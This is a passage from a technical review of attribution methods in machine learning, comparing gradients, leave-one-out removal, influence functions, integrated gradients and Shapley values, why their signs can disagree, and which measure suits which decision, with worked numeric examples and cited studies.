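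The sign can depend on the second of those runs. Suppose training in the mean example stopped early, at an estimate of 2, on its way down to 1. Finishing training on all four values gives 1, and finishing it without one of the zeros gives 1.33, so removing the zero raises the estimate by 0.33. If we compared 1.33 with the early estimate of 2 instead, removing the zero would seem to lower the estimate by 0.67. The Bregman response avoids this problem by treating 2 as the starting optimum, and it gives 2.67, which is also a rise.

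Wei and colleagues describe retraining from scratch as a measure of contribution, or what the example added over the whole of training. They describe further training as a measure of sensitivity, or how much the finished model still depends on having the example in the data. The two methods give the same result for a convex model trained to its minimum, but they can differ for a neural network because a short period of further training may not undo what the model learned from the example earlier.

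They compared further training with several gradient methods on four tabular datasets, one set of photographs and one of film reviews. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which takes signs into account. On the tabular data, the simplest methods, which leave out the Hessian, matched further training well at first but less well as training continued. Influence functions matched less well at their best but were more stable. All the methods did much worse on photographs and text.

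In that comparison, subtracting the result of further training on all the data left a bias that varied over time, so for the main results Wei and colleagues subtracted the average result over the left-out examples instead. A positive score then means that an example helped more than the average example in the sample. An example that helped less than average gets a negative score, even though it helped.

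### When chance decides the sign

Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found that test accuracy could differ by more than 1 percentage point between training runs identical except for the random seed. One example among thousands usually has a much smaller effect.

Suppose that removing an example raises the test loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 0.01. If we train one model with the example and one without it, the difference between their losses has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so the measured effect has the wrong sign 47% of the time. Averaging over 100 runs of each kind reduces this to 24%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 540 runs of each.

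In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, and they describe leave-one-out as "not broken, just noisy". They used unrolled differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every step of training, to predict the effect of removing single examples. The correlation between these predictions and the results from individual retrained models was close to zero, but it approached 0.9 when they compared averages over hundreds of seeds.

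This explanation for the poor match in neural networks differs from Bae and colleagues', though both can be true. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, if training runs long enough and settles in a local minimum, unrolled differentiation converges to the influence function, except for a component along directions in which the training loss is flat. Influence functions may therefore predict the average shift across many runs even when they can't predict the outcome of a single run.

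For further training, Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 seeds, which brought the results closer to the gradient estimates. Most of the improvement came from the first 10 or 20 seeds.

Gradient-based scores depend on chance too. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the scores from three common methods change when only the order of the training data changes. It proposes a hypothesis test that compares the distributions of results with and without the example, to distinguish the example's effect from random variation.

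Removing a training point can also have an important effect that the average doesn't show. In one of Mlodozeniec and colleagues' experiments, removing a certain point barely changed the average prediction but made the predictions vary much more between runs. You can learn little about such a point from the sign of its average effect. On the concrete data, the tenth of example groups with the largest effects on the average and the tenth with the largest effects on the variance had only 8% of their groups in common.

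### Differentiating through training

Influence functions use only the final parameters, so they ignore the path of training. *HYDRA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that removing an example can lead training to a different minimum with a very different test loss. Its method tracks the effect of an example's weight through every training step, but leaves out the Hessian to save time.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of the final test loss with respect to each training example's weight. It fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so that the same dataset always gives the same model. The question then becomes how that particular model would have turned out with different data. The method works backwards through the training run, calculating at each step how each example's weight affected the update and how that update affected the final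 test loss. Summing these effects over all steps gives the derivative.

They tested the predictions by repeatedly removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For an image classifier, the rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predicted losses were also close to the actual ones in absolute terms. Accuracy fell when they removed up to 20% of the data, because a straight-line approximation gets worse farther from its starting point.

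These figures are for groups of examples, and Ilyas and Engstrom do not report how often the sign is right for a single example. For groups, the correlations allow a rough estimate of how often the sign is wrong. If the predicted and actual changes in loss are both bell-shaped and centred on zero, a rank correlation of 0.96 means that about 9% of predictions have the wrong sign, mostly for small changes. A correlation of 0.25 means that about 42% do, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

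The assumption about the centre is plausible. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reports that the scores of all the training examples for one test example average almost zero, so the positive and negative influences nearly cancel.

Single examples should be easier than groups in one respect, because removing one is a smaller change. This holds only if training is smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight changes the gradient only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the influence of the data used in those steps.

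For each test example, the method takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced the underlying algorithm and applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues reduce the compute needed when there are many test examples. A single backward pass can measure a weighted combination of several test losses, so they choose a few informative combinations and estimate the individual scores from those. With the same number of passes, their two methods did better than the alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. One method was designed to recover the scores and the other to predict the results of retraining, and each was best at the task it was designed for.

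A sign found with a fixed seed may not hold for other seeds, because an example can lower the loss in one run and raise it in another. A developer who plans to train a new model therefore needs the average over several runs. Linearisation errors can also occur when the gradient is exact. In the mean example, the influence function already gives the exact gradient, so differentiating through the whole of training would still predict a fall of 0.6, when the loss actually rises by 0.2.

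## Can averaging over levels or combinations settle the conflict?

Averaging can give scores that add up exactly to the total change in output, which gradients and removal effects generally don't. But an averaged score only assigns each contributor a share of that total. The share can be negative even when a little more of the contributor would help, or positive even when deleting it would help.

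### Two kinds of average

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages slopes. It moves all the contributors together in a straight line from their baselines to their present values. With x and b now standing for the whole lists of present values and baselines, the score of contributor i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt.

Shapley values average removal effects. Let v(S) be the output when the contributors in the set S are present and the rest are at their baselines. Suppose the contributors join one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of contributor i is the average change in output when it joins:

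φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the size of S, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. Leave-one-out removal uses only the set that contains every contributor except i.

Both methods satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores add up to F(x) − F(b). For integrated gradients, this follows from the chain rule, because the slopes, each multiplied by that contributor's difference from the baseline, add up to the rate at which F changes along the line. For Shapley values, the changes in any one joining order add up to F(x) − F(b), so their averages over all orders do too.

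### An example with two contributors

Let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² − 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂, where both contributors have value 1 and baseline 0. The output is −0.2 when both are present and 0 when both are absent.

| Measure | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times difference | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Removal effect | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Shapley value | −0.4 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

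Only the two averages add up to the change in output. The removal effects count the interaction term 0.4x₁x₂ twice, because removing either contributor eliminates the whole term. The averages give half of it to each contributor.

If x₁ moves alone while x₂ stays at 1, the slope for x₁ is 2t − 1.2. Its average is −0.2, which equals the removal effect because completeness assigns the whole change in output to the only contributor that moved. When both move together, x₂ is also at level t, so the slope for x₁ is 2t − 1.6 + 0.4t. The interaction term is now below 0.4 until the end of the path, which lowers the average to −0.4.

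Different paths can satisfy completeness and still give different scores. If x₁ moves from 0 to 1 before x₂ does, x₁ scores −0.6 and x₂ scores +0.4. If x₂ moves first, x₁ scores −0.2 and x₂ scores 0. Both pairs add up to −0.2. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to contributors with interchangeable roles and equal values.

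### Shapley values as integrated gradients

Shapley values are also integrated gradients, but of a different function. Let f be Owen's multilinear extension, the expected output when each contributor joins independently with a given probability. Then

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (t, …, t) dt,

a formula that *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* calls Owen's theorem. At t = 1, the slope of f is the leave-one-out removal effect, as shown earlier. A Shapley value can therefore differ in sign from a removal effect for the same reason that a removal effect can differ from a gradient: one is the average slope over a path and the other is the slope at the end.

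In the example, f = −0.6x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂. As t goes from 0 to 1, the slope of f with respect to x₁ rises from −0.6 to −0.2, while the slope of F rises from −1.6 to +0.8. Both slopes average −0.4.

The two methods agree here because F is a sum of functions of one contributor plus a multilinear function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) studies this class. For other functions the methods can differ, as in Sundararajan and colleagues' example of min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baselines of 0. Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always smaller than x₂, so integrated gradients give x₁ the entire output of 1. Shapley values give each contributor 1/2, because the output appears only when the second contributor is added, and each comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

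The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Sundararajan and colleagues say integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. An exact Shapley value requires every combination of the other contributors, and for an image of 100 by 100 pixels, adding the pixels in just one order takes 10,000 runs of the model. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains how to use the integral to approximate the Shapley value with less computation, by choosing some values of t and drawing random sets at each.

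### What an average hides

The next table gives the scores of x₁ for three functions, again with both contributors at 1 and baselines of 0.

| Function | Gradient | Removal effect | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² − 1.6x₁ + 0.4x₁x₂ | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂ | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| x₁²x₂ − 0.6x₁ | +1.4 | +0.4 | +0.07 | −0.1 |

In the top row, both averages are negative, although a slight increase in x₁ would raise the output.

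In the middle row, both averages are positive, although deleting x₁ would raise the output from 0.5 to 1. Each contributor adds 1 on its own but subtracts 0.5 when the other is already present. Two drugs that work separately but interfere with each other could behave like this. Each drug's positive average is its fair share of the benefit of taking both instead of neither, but a patient who already takes both would do better to stop one.

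In the bottom row, the gradient and the removal effect are both positive but the Shapley value is negative, so averaging over combinations introduces a conflict. The two averaging methods also disagree in sign, since integrated gradients remain slightly positive.

These differences matter to someone who wants to change a decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) tested LIME and SHAP (a family of methods based on Shapley values) on lending models and found that both could highlight features that were uninformative or misleading for this purpose. Even a score with the right sign may not help, because the person may be unable to change the feature. For one model and dataset, 41.0% of the people studied could have reversed the decision by changing a single feature, and 22.2% had no way to reverse it.

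### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general. Their theorems cover any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The theorems also assume that the model comes from a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, a user who infers the model's behaviour from the scores may do no better than random guessing.

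A case with one contributor shows why. Take a baseline of 0, a present value of 1, and two possible models:

- Model A is F = x.
- Model B is F = 3x up to x = 0.5, and F = 2 − x after that.

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives a score of +1 for both. But at x = 1, raising x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Suppose a user who sees +1 guesses with probability p that raising x raises the output. The guess is right with probability p for A and 1 − p for B, so the user's average accuracy over the two models is 1/2, the same as from ignoring the score and tossing a coin.

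The example works because B can curve between the baseline and the point of interest. If the user knew the model was linear, a score of +1 would settle the question. With many contributors, the same argument applies to a sum of such functions.

Leave-one-out removal fails the same test, since it also gives +1 for both models. The gradient passes, giving +1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients can succeed when the question is local enough. Their main advice is to define the question, then answer it by running the model repeatedly. For example, at x = 1.1, model A outputs 1.1 and model B outputs 0.9.

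The theorems describe what can happen in the worst case, and they limit the conclusions that a user can draw from the scores. They do not give the share of real predictions for which an averaged score misleads, or show that the axioms contradict one another. Integrated gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, although Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

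### Replies and related results

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) treats the result as unsurprising, because nobody should expect a list of separate scores to describe a highly nonlinear model. It argues that the failure occurs even in simple functions. In the product x₁x₂ with x₁ = x₂ = 1, removing either input or both lowers the output by 1, so accurate scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1. Leave-one-out scores of 1 and 1 overstate the effect of removing both inputs by 1. Shapley values of 1/2 and 1/2 understate the effect of each single removal by 1/2. The total error over the three removals is 1 in both cases, and no other pair of scores has a lower total.

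You et al. calculate that the lowest possible total error grows exponentially with the number of features in the product, but so does the number of sets that a tester could remove. Their fitted formula gives a total of about 185,000 for 20 features, across more than a million sets. That is an average error of about 0.18 per set, compared with 0.33 for two features.

Their solution is to score groups of features. In the main example, x₁ alone would score −0.6 and the pair would score +0.4. Removing x₁ eliminates both terms, for an effect of −0.2, and removing x₂ eliminates only the pair's term, for an effect of +0.4. The group scores reproduce both removal effects and still add up to −0.2, which resolves the conflict between removal and completeness. They don't show that the slope for x₁ is +0.8, so the conflict between removal and gradients remains. You and colleagues also complain that Bilodeau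 and colleagues offer no clear way forward, but Bilodeau and colleagues do advise querying the model directly.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, object to the axioms themselves. If a function depends on only one feature, completeness and the rule that irrelevant features score zero already force that feature's score to equal its removal effect. For a smooth model, adding linearity makes every score equal to gradient times difference plus a remainder. Under a further continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the remainder. In the main example, the remainders are −1.2 and −0.2, and the first, which belongs to x₁, is large enough to reverse the sign of that feature's gradient term, +0.8.

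One proposal is to keep linearity and drop completeness. For inputs between 0 and 1, one version of this method scores a feature by holding it at its present value and averaging the output over all values of the other features. This gives −0.4 for x₁ and −0.27 for x₂ in the example. Dropping completeness changes the meaning of the sign again, because each score is now an average output instead of a change from a baseline. The score for x₂ is therefore negative even though raising x₂ never lowers the output.

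The failure extends beyond averages. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a less complex set, where complexity is the set's ability to fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, and SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. The gradient still describes tiny changes correctly, but it reveals almost nothing about larger ones. Gradients become informative for models with low slopes and curvature, and SHAP for shallow trees. A developer could also make an explanation informative by vouching that it holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

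*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns differences between models, which averaging within one model cannot remove. With the two matching sensors from earlier, one accurate model could use only the first and another only the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must differ between them, so it cannot also be stable.

### Reweighting the path

An average also depends on the weight given to each part of the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) draws the baseline at random from the line between the original baseline and the input, and averages the resulting scores. This is the same as weighting the slope at each point by the probability that the random baseline lies before that point, so slopes near the input get the most weight.

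If every point on the line is equally likely to be the baseline, the weight at level t is t. In the main example, the score of x₁ is then ∫₀¹ t(2.4t − 1.6) dt = 0 instead of −0.4. Always starting from the halfway point makes it +0.1. As in the earlier quadratic example, the choice of weights determines the sign. Random baselines also break completeness. The gap is the average output at the random baselines minus the output at the original one. With equally likely points, this gap is −0.33, and the scores add up to +0.13 instead of −0.2.

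*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* tested whether an average should keep the signs of the gradients along the path. Its method, ERIG, divides each small change in output among the features using nonnegative weights that sum to one, with larger weights for features with larger squared gradients. The scores are complete, and they can be negative because the output can fall. A signed version, SERIG, multiplies each weight by the sign of that feature's gradient.

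The signed and unsigned versions did well on different tests with six image networks. Keeping the signs raised the overlap between the highlighted areas and the object from 0.11–0.16 to 0.18–0.25, although fewer pixels were classified correctly. The signed maps were also worse at identifying the pixels that the network relied on. When the researchers revealed pixels in order of score, ViT-Base's average confidence was 0.41 with the signed maps, compared with 0.69 with the unsigned ones. The signed maps also changed 2 to 200 times as much as the unsigned maps when the researchers altered the images slightly. Their explanation is that the signs make a feature's contributions cancel if its gradient keeps changing direction, which happens more in the background than on the object. They keep the unsigned version as the default and suggest the signed one for locating objects.

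None of these tests checks whether a score has the same sign as a removal effect, and in the main example neither version is reliable. With equal weights, which ERIG approaches at its smoothest setting, the unsigned scores are −0.1 for both contributors, although raising x₂ never lowers the output. The signed scores are +0.34 for x₁ and −0.1 for x₂. While increases in x₁ are lowering the output, its gradient and the change in output are both negative, so multiplying them gives x₁ positive credit for the fall. Integrated gradients avoid this error because they add up each contributor's own slopes instead of dividing the total change.

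## Which measure should be used for which decision?

A score is useful for a decision if it describes the effect of the change being considered. Someone deciding whether to delete a contributor needs its leave-one-out score, and someone deciding whether to adjust it slightly needs its gradient.

| Decision | Measure | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one item | Removal effect | The other weights change as they will after the real deletion |
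| Replace one item | Output with the item minus output with its replacement | The replacement is the one that will really be used |
| Adjust one item slightly | Gradient | If the weights must sum to one, use the fixed-sum gradient |
| Delete several items | Removal effect of the whole group | The test removes exactly the items that will go |
| Divide credit for a result | Shapley values or integrated gradients | The people sharing the credit accept the baseline |

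*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* describes a medical research team that used Shapley values when it needed the removal effect. The team wanted to know whether dropping a clinical trial's eligibility rules would change the hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival. They concluded that rules with Shapley values near zero had no effect. But suppose a rule raises the outcome by 1 when it is the only rule and lowers it by 1 when added to a second rule. Its Shapley value is 0, yet dropping it from a trial that uses both rules would raise the outcome by 1.

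### When both signs are right

The earlier example F(w) = w² − 1.2w, at w = 1, has an output of −0.20, a removal effect of −0.2 and a gradient of +0.8. Several actions are possible:

| Action | New output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut w to 0.9 | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| Raise w to 1.1 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Delete the contributor | 0 | +0.20 |
| Raise w to 1.2 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Raise w to 1.3 | +0.13 | +0.33 |

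The negative removal effect and the positive gradient are both correct, because deleting the contributor helps and so does a small increase in w. The best action depends on which changes are possible. If w cannot go above 1.1, deletion is best. If the contributor has to stay and w can only move by 0.1, raising w is best. If w can go above 1.2, raising it past that point is better than deletion.

Following the gradient in small steps can therefore lead to a poor result. With a limit of 1.1, every small increase improves the output, but the output only reaches −0.11, while deletion would have brought it to 0.

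A contributor with a small positive removal effect may still be worth deleting if it uses a lot of memory or is expensive.

### Why removal effects cannot be added up

Suppose two documents in a language model's prompt each contain the answer to a question. The model answers correctly with probability 0.90 with both documents, 0.91 with either one alone (a shorter prompt is less distracting), and 0.20 with neither.

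Deleting both documents would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.20, so the pair has a removal effect of +0.70. Each document alone has a removal effect of 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01, which makes it look slightly harmful. Adding these two effects would give the wrong prediction for deleting both, a rise to 0.92, because each document can substitute for the other when only one is deleted.

For any two contributors, the error from adding their effects is

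R(pair) − R(first) − R(second) = F(first only) + F(second only) − F(both) − F(neither).

Here the error is 0.91 + 0.91 − 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.72. It is zero only if the contributors do not interact.

One precaution is to delete a single item, then remeasure the rest. Once one document has gone, the removal effect of the other rises from −0.01 to +0.71, a clear reason to keep it. But this can miss items that should be removed together. If two documents contain the same false claim, and either is enough to mislead the model, removing one changes nothing, so only a joint test would show the benefit of removing both. Fifty documents form 1,225 pairs, so it makes sense to start with likely substitutes, such as documents with similar content.

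The Shapley value of each document is +0.35, the average of 0.71 and −0.01. As with the two drugs described earlier, the Shapley value divides the credit fairly but is a poor guide for deciding whether to delete one of the documents.

A single ranking also cannot always give the best set of every size. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that it can if each best set of features contains the next smaller one. Suppose document C hints at the answer and alone gives it a probability of 0.6, while A and B each hold half of the answer and give it 0.3 alone but 0.9 together. If C with either of them gives 0.65, the best single document is C but the best pair is A and B, so no ranking can produce both choices.

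### How to investigate a disagreement

When a gradient and a removal effect have opposite signs, these checks can find the cause:

1. Put both scores in the same sign convention, "with minus without", and use the same output for both. A logit and a probability are different outputs, and a loss reverses the sign of a score.
2. Use the same baseline and the same rule for the other weights. Multiply the gradient by the contributor's difference from its baseline. If removal renormalises the weights, use the fixed-sum gradient.
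3. Measure the output at several levels between absence and presence.
4. Remove likely substitutes, both on their own and together with the contributor.
5. Repeat any measurement that varies between runs, until the average is clearly different from zero.

The first two checks usually need little or no new computation, and they remove disagreements that come only from how the scores were calculated. The third check is for a dip or a peak in the output along the path. For the quadratic, the outputs at w = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 are 0, −0.24, −0.35, −0.34 and −0.20, so three extra measurements are enough to reveal the dip. If the measured outputs only rise or only fall, the signs should agree, and any remaining disagreement comes from noise, an earlier mistake or a narrow dip between the measured levels. With thousands of contributors, the reliability score described earlier can help decide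 which ones to measure first.

The fourth check can explain a dip. In the earlier example of a suppressed substitute, the contributor's removal effect was −0.5. Disabling the substitute first changes the effect to +1, because the output is then 1 with the contributor and 0 without it. If the substitute will still be available after deletion, −0.5 is the right number for deciding whether to delete the contributor.

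The order can change when noise is the main problem. A single pair of training runs gives almost no evidence about the sign of one training example's effect, so the repeated measurements should then come before any search for a dip.

Sarpong and Commey propose a similar procedure for any two attribution methods. A researcher first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then compares their baselines and definitions of absence. Next, the researcher estimates each method's approximation error by running it with more computation. The researcher should report a real disagreement only if the methods still differ. The procedure has no step for testing intermediate levels, so a researcher could confirm the disagreement in the quadratic without finding the dip that causes it.

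If two removal methods disagree because of an interaction, splitting the data may help. In the model 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄, described earlier, X₂ is always 1 or −1. The two removal methods disagree about X₁ over all the data, but both give 3x₁ among the cases with X₂ = 1. An algorithm by Herbinger and colleagues searches for such splits automatically. Splitting on another feature would not remove a dip that a contributor creates by itself.

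### Methods as local approximations

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) explains in general why methods disagree. It shows that eight common methods all approximate the model with a linear function, but over different sets of inputs, called neighbourhoods.

In their framework, f is the model, x₀ the input, and ξ a random change to the input, drawn from a distribution Z. The explanation is the linear function g that minimises the average loss

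E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

The loss ℓ measures how badly g matches f at the changed input. For the gradient methods, it is the squared distance between the gradients of f and g. For the removal methods, it is the squared difference between their outputs. The neighbourhoods are as follows, with C-LIME a version of LIME for continuous inputs:

| Method | Changes to the input |
|---|---|
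| Raw gradient | Tiny random additions |
| SmoothGrad, C-LIME | Larger random additions |
| Gradient times input | Scaling the whole input down very slightly |
| Integrated gradients | Scaling the whole input by factors from 0 to 1 |
| Occlusion | Switching single features on or off |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | Switching off random sets of features, with different weights on the sets |

For the quadratic, the two measures have opposite signs. The gradient gives a line with slope +0.8 through the output at w = 1, while removal gives a line with slope −0.2 through the outputs at w = 0 and w = 1.

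| w | True output | Gradient's line | Removal's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | −0.60 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 1.1 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.22 |

The gradient's line is accurate near w = 1 but very poor at w = 0. Removal's line is exact at w = 0 but wrongly predicts that raising w to 1.1 would lower the output. At w = 0.5, halfway between absence and presence, both lines are off by 0.25.

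Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Every linear function has a largest error over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest that this error can be. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its largest error is at least d. For the quadratic between 0 and 1, d is 0.125, so every straight line is wrong by at least that much somewhere. The theorem doesn't show that the neighbourhood with the large error matters in practice. If the model is linear, d is zero, so the theorem places no limit on the explanation's accuracy.

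To choose between methods, Han and colleagues propose a rule they call model recovery, which requires a method to return the model itself when the model is simple enough. For a linear model F = wx, the raw gradient returns the weight w, while occlusion and gradient times input return wx. They therefore recommend the following:

- For continuous inputs, use raw gradients, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, or versions of gradient times input and integrated gradients that leave out the multiplication by the input.
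- For inputs that are always 0 or 1, use occlusion, LIME or KernelSHAP.
- For other discrete inputs, design a new method, because none of the eight is suitable.

After that, the user picks the neighbourhood that best fits the situation.

One argument against removal for continuous inputs is that it compares the output at only two points. If F = sin(πx), the output is 0 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the removal effect at x = 1 is zero even though the output rises to 1 in between.

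The model-recovery rule favours sensitivity, though, because it counts w as the right answer and wx as a failure. In the earlier investment example, wx is the $105,000 that the first investment contributes to the final capital, which is what some users want to know. The advice on choosing a neighbourhood is more useful. The neighbourhood should include the change that the user is considering.

### Why deletion tests favour removal methods

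A deletion test replaces the highest-scoring features first, so its first step is a leave-one-out removal. If the test uses the same output and replacement as the leave-one-out method, no other method can do better at that step.

Huang and Chan say that, in theory, no other method should score higher than their removal method on deletion tests that measure changes in probability. The example of the two documents shows that this cannot hold in general beyond the first deletion. Both documents have slightly negative removal effects, so a removal method would rank them below an irrelevant document, even though removing both greatly lowers the probability.

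In their own test, Huang and Chan remove 5% of the tokens at a time and count how often the model's answer changes. The scores below are averages over two sets of film reviews and a set of yes-or-no questions, and higher is better. The times are for one film review.

| Method | Llama | Mistral | Seconds on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.286 | 0.283 | 45.2 |
| Gradient times input | 0.265 | 0.260 | 0.63 |
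| Raw gradient | 0.246 | 0.259 | 0.63 |
| Random scores | 0.231 | 0.238 | |

Removal had the highest average on Llama and the second highest on Mistral, behind attention weights. But on the yes-or-no questions, both gradient methods beat removal on both models. A removal method does have an advantage in these tests, but it doesn't always do better, and here it took about 70 times as long to compute.

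Changing how the test alters the features can reverse the result. Han and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of life expectancy in different countries, then altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a method is good, altering these features should barely affect the output. When they set the features to zero, the best methods were occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When they added random noise instead, raw gradients and SmoothGrad were best.

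*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) proves a similar result for linear models. Occlusion and gradient times input achieve the best possible score when the deletion test sets features to zero, while raw gradients and SmoothGrad do so when it adds uniform noise. In the investment example, the first investment matters more if the test sets the investments to zero. The second matters more if the test adds a random amount between $0 and $1 to each, because this changes the final capital by about $5 on average for the second investment and $0.53 for the first.

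The same problem appears in large networks. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on an image classifier, and the ranking depended heavily on what replaced the removed features. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, the order of the top two methods also changed with the replacement. Picard and colleagues got more stable rankings from the reverse test, which starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring features back. But 80% of that test's score came from images very unlike those the classifier normally sees, so the stability is not evidence that the rankings are right.

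Tests that keep only the highest-scoring features can also give high marks to a method that hides evidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) point out in *Don't be fooled* that a method scoring features for one class ranks the features that count against that class last. The test then leaves those features out, so the class looks more likely than it does on the full input. In their example, a hospital note contains the phrase "denies chest pain", and leaving out "denies" might raise the apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. Retraining the model on the altered inputs doesn't solve this problem, because of the leak that Cai and colleagues found.

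Møller and colleagues train a network to produce attributions that score as high as possible on the tests. This makes sense for a user who wants exactly what the tests measure. For other users, a high score is weaker evidence because the network was trained to achieve it, so the researchers' additional robustness tests are important.

### Is removal the reference standard?

There is a good case for treating removal as the standard when the gradient is used only to approximate it with less computation, as in attribution patching and many uses of influence functions. In these cases, if the gradient estimate and a careful removal measurement have opposite signs, the estimate is wrong. Removal also works on any model, and other researchers can repeat it.

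Some researchers use removal to settle disagreements between attribution methods generally. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain activity, suggests that when methods disagree, users can choose the one with the best faithfulness scores. These scores come partly from perturbing the input.

Removal should not be the standard for judging the gradient when the decision is about a small change. At w = 1 in the quadratic, the removal effect of −0.2 is no reason to doubt that raising w to 1.1 would help. Removal also doesn't provide a single standard, because the sign of its effect can depend on what replaces the removed part.

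*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) considers the view that attribution methods measure different things, so their disagreement is expected and informative. It concludes that researchers should test several methods and name the one behind each claim, as they would name a statistical test. This is sound advice, but a user making a decision still has to choose one method.

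A method can also get the best score on a deletion test without helping people much. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) found that three such scores were poor predictors of how much the attributions helped people in practice. Disagreement between methods can also matter less than it seems. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that two methods can rank training examples very differently on average and still be useful substitutes for each other on a particular task.

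It is generally better to measure the result of the proposed change itself, in line with the advice in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* to query the model directly. That result is the removal effect for a deletion and F(1.1) − F(1) for an increase from 1 to 1.1.

### What practitioners do, and what they could report

Few practitioners seem to choose a measure based on the decision it will inform. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One described a loan denial in which one method gave bankruptcy a positive score and another gave it a negative score. This person thought the prediction could be trusted based on the first explanation but not the second. Both scores could have been right if the methods used different baselines or measured different changes.

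In a separate study, they showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. People said that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of their responses. When asked which explanation they would rely on, they gave three main kinds of reason:

- One method had better theory behind it or was more recent (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
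- LIME and SHAP are better for data in tables (23%).

Popularity may have played a part. People chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7.0%.

Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, five had no way of resolving the conflict, and two suggested using a measure such as fidelity. The sample is small and dates from 2022, but none of the main reasons concerned the decision the explanation was meant to inform.

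Better reporting would at least make the causes of a disagreement easier to find. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use feature attribution:

| Part | Items |
|---|---|
| The question | 1. The model and the output explained<br>2. What counts as a feature, and whether the scores keep their signs<br>3. The baseline |
| The method | 4. How features are made absent<br>5. The path, or the combinations of features sampled<br>6. Which axioms the method satisfies<br>7. Approximation error, random seeds and uncertainty |
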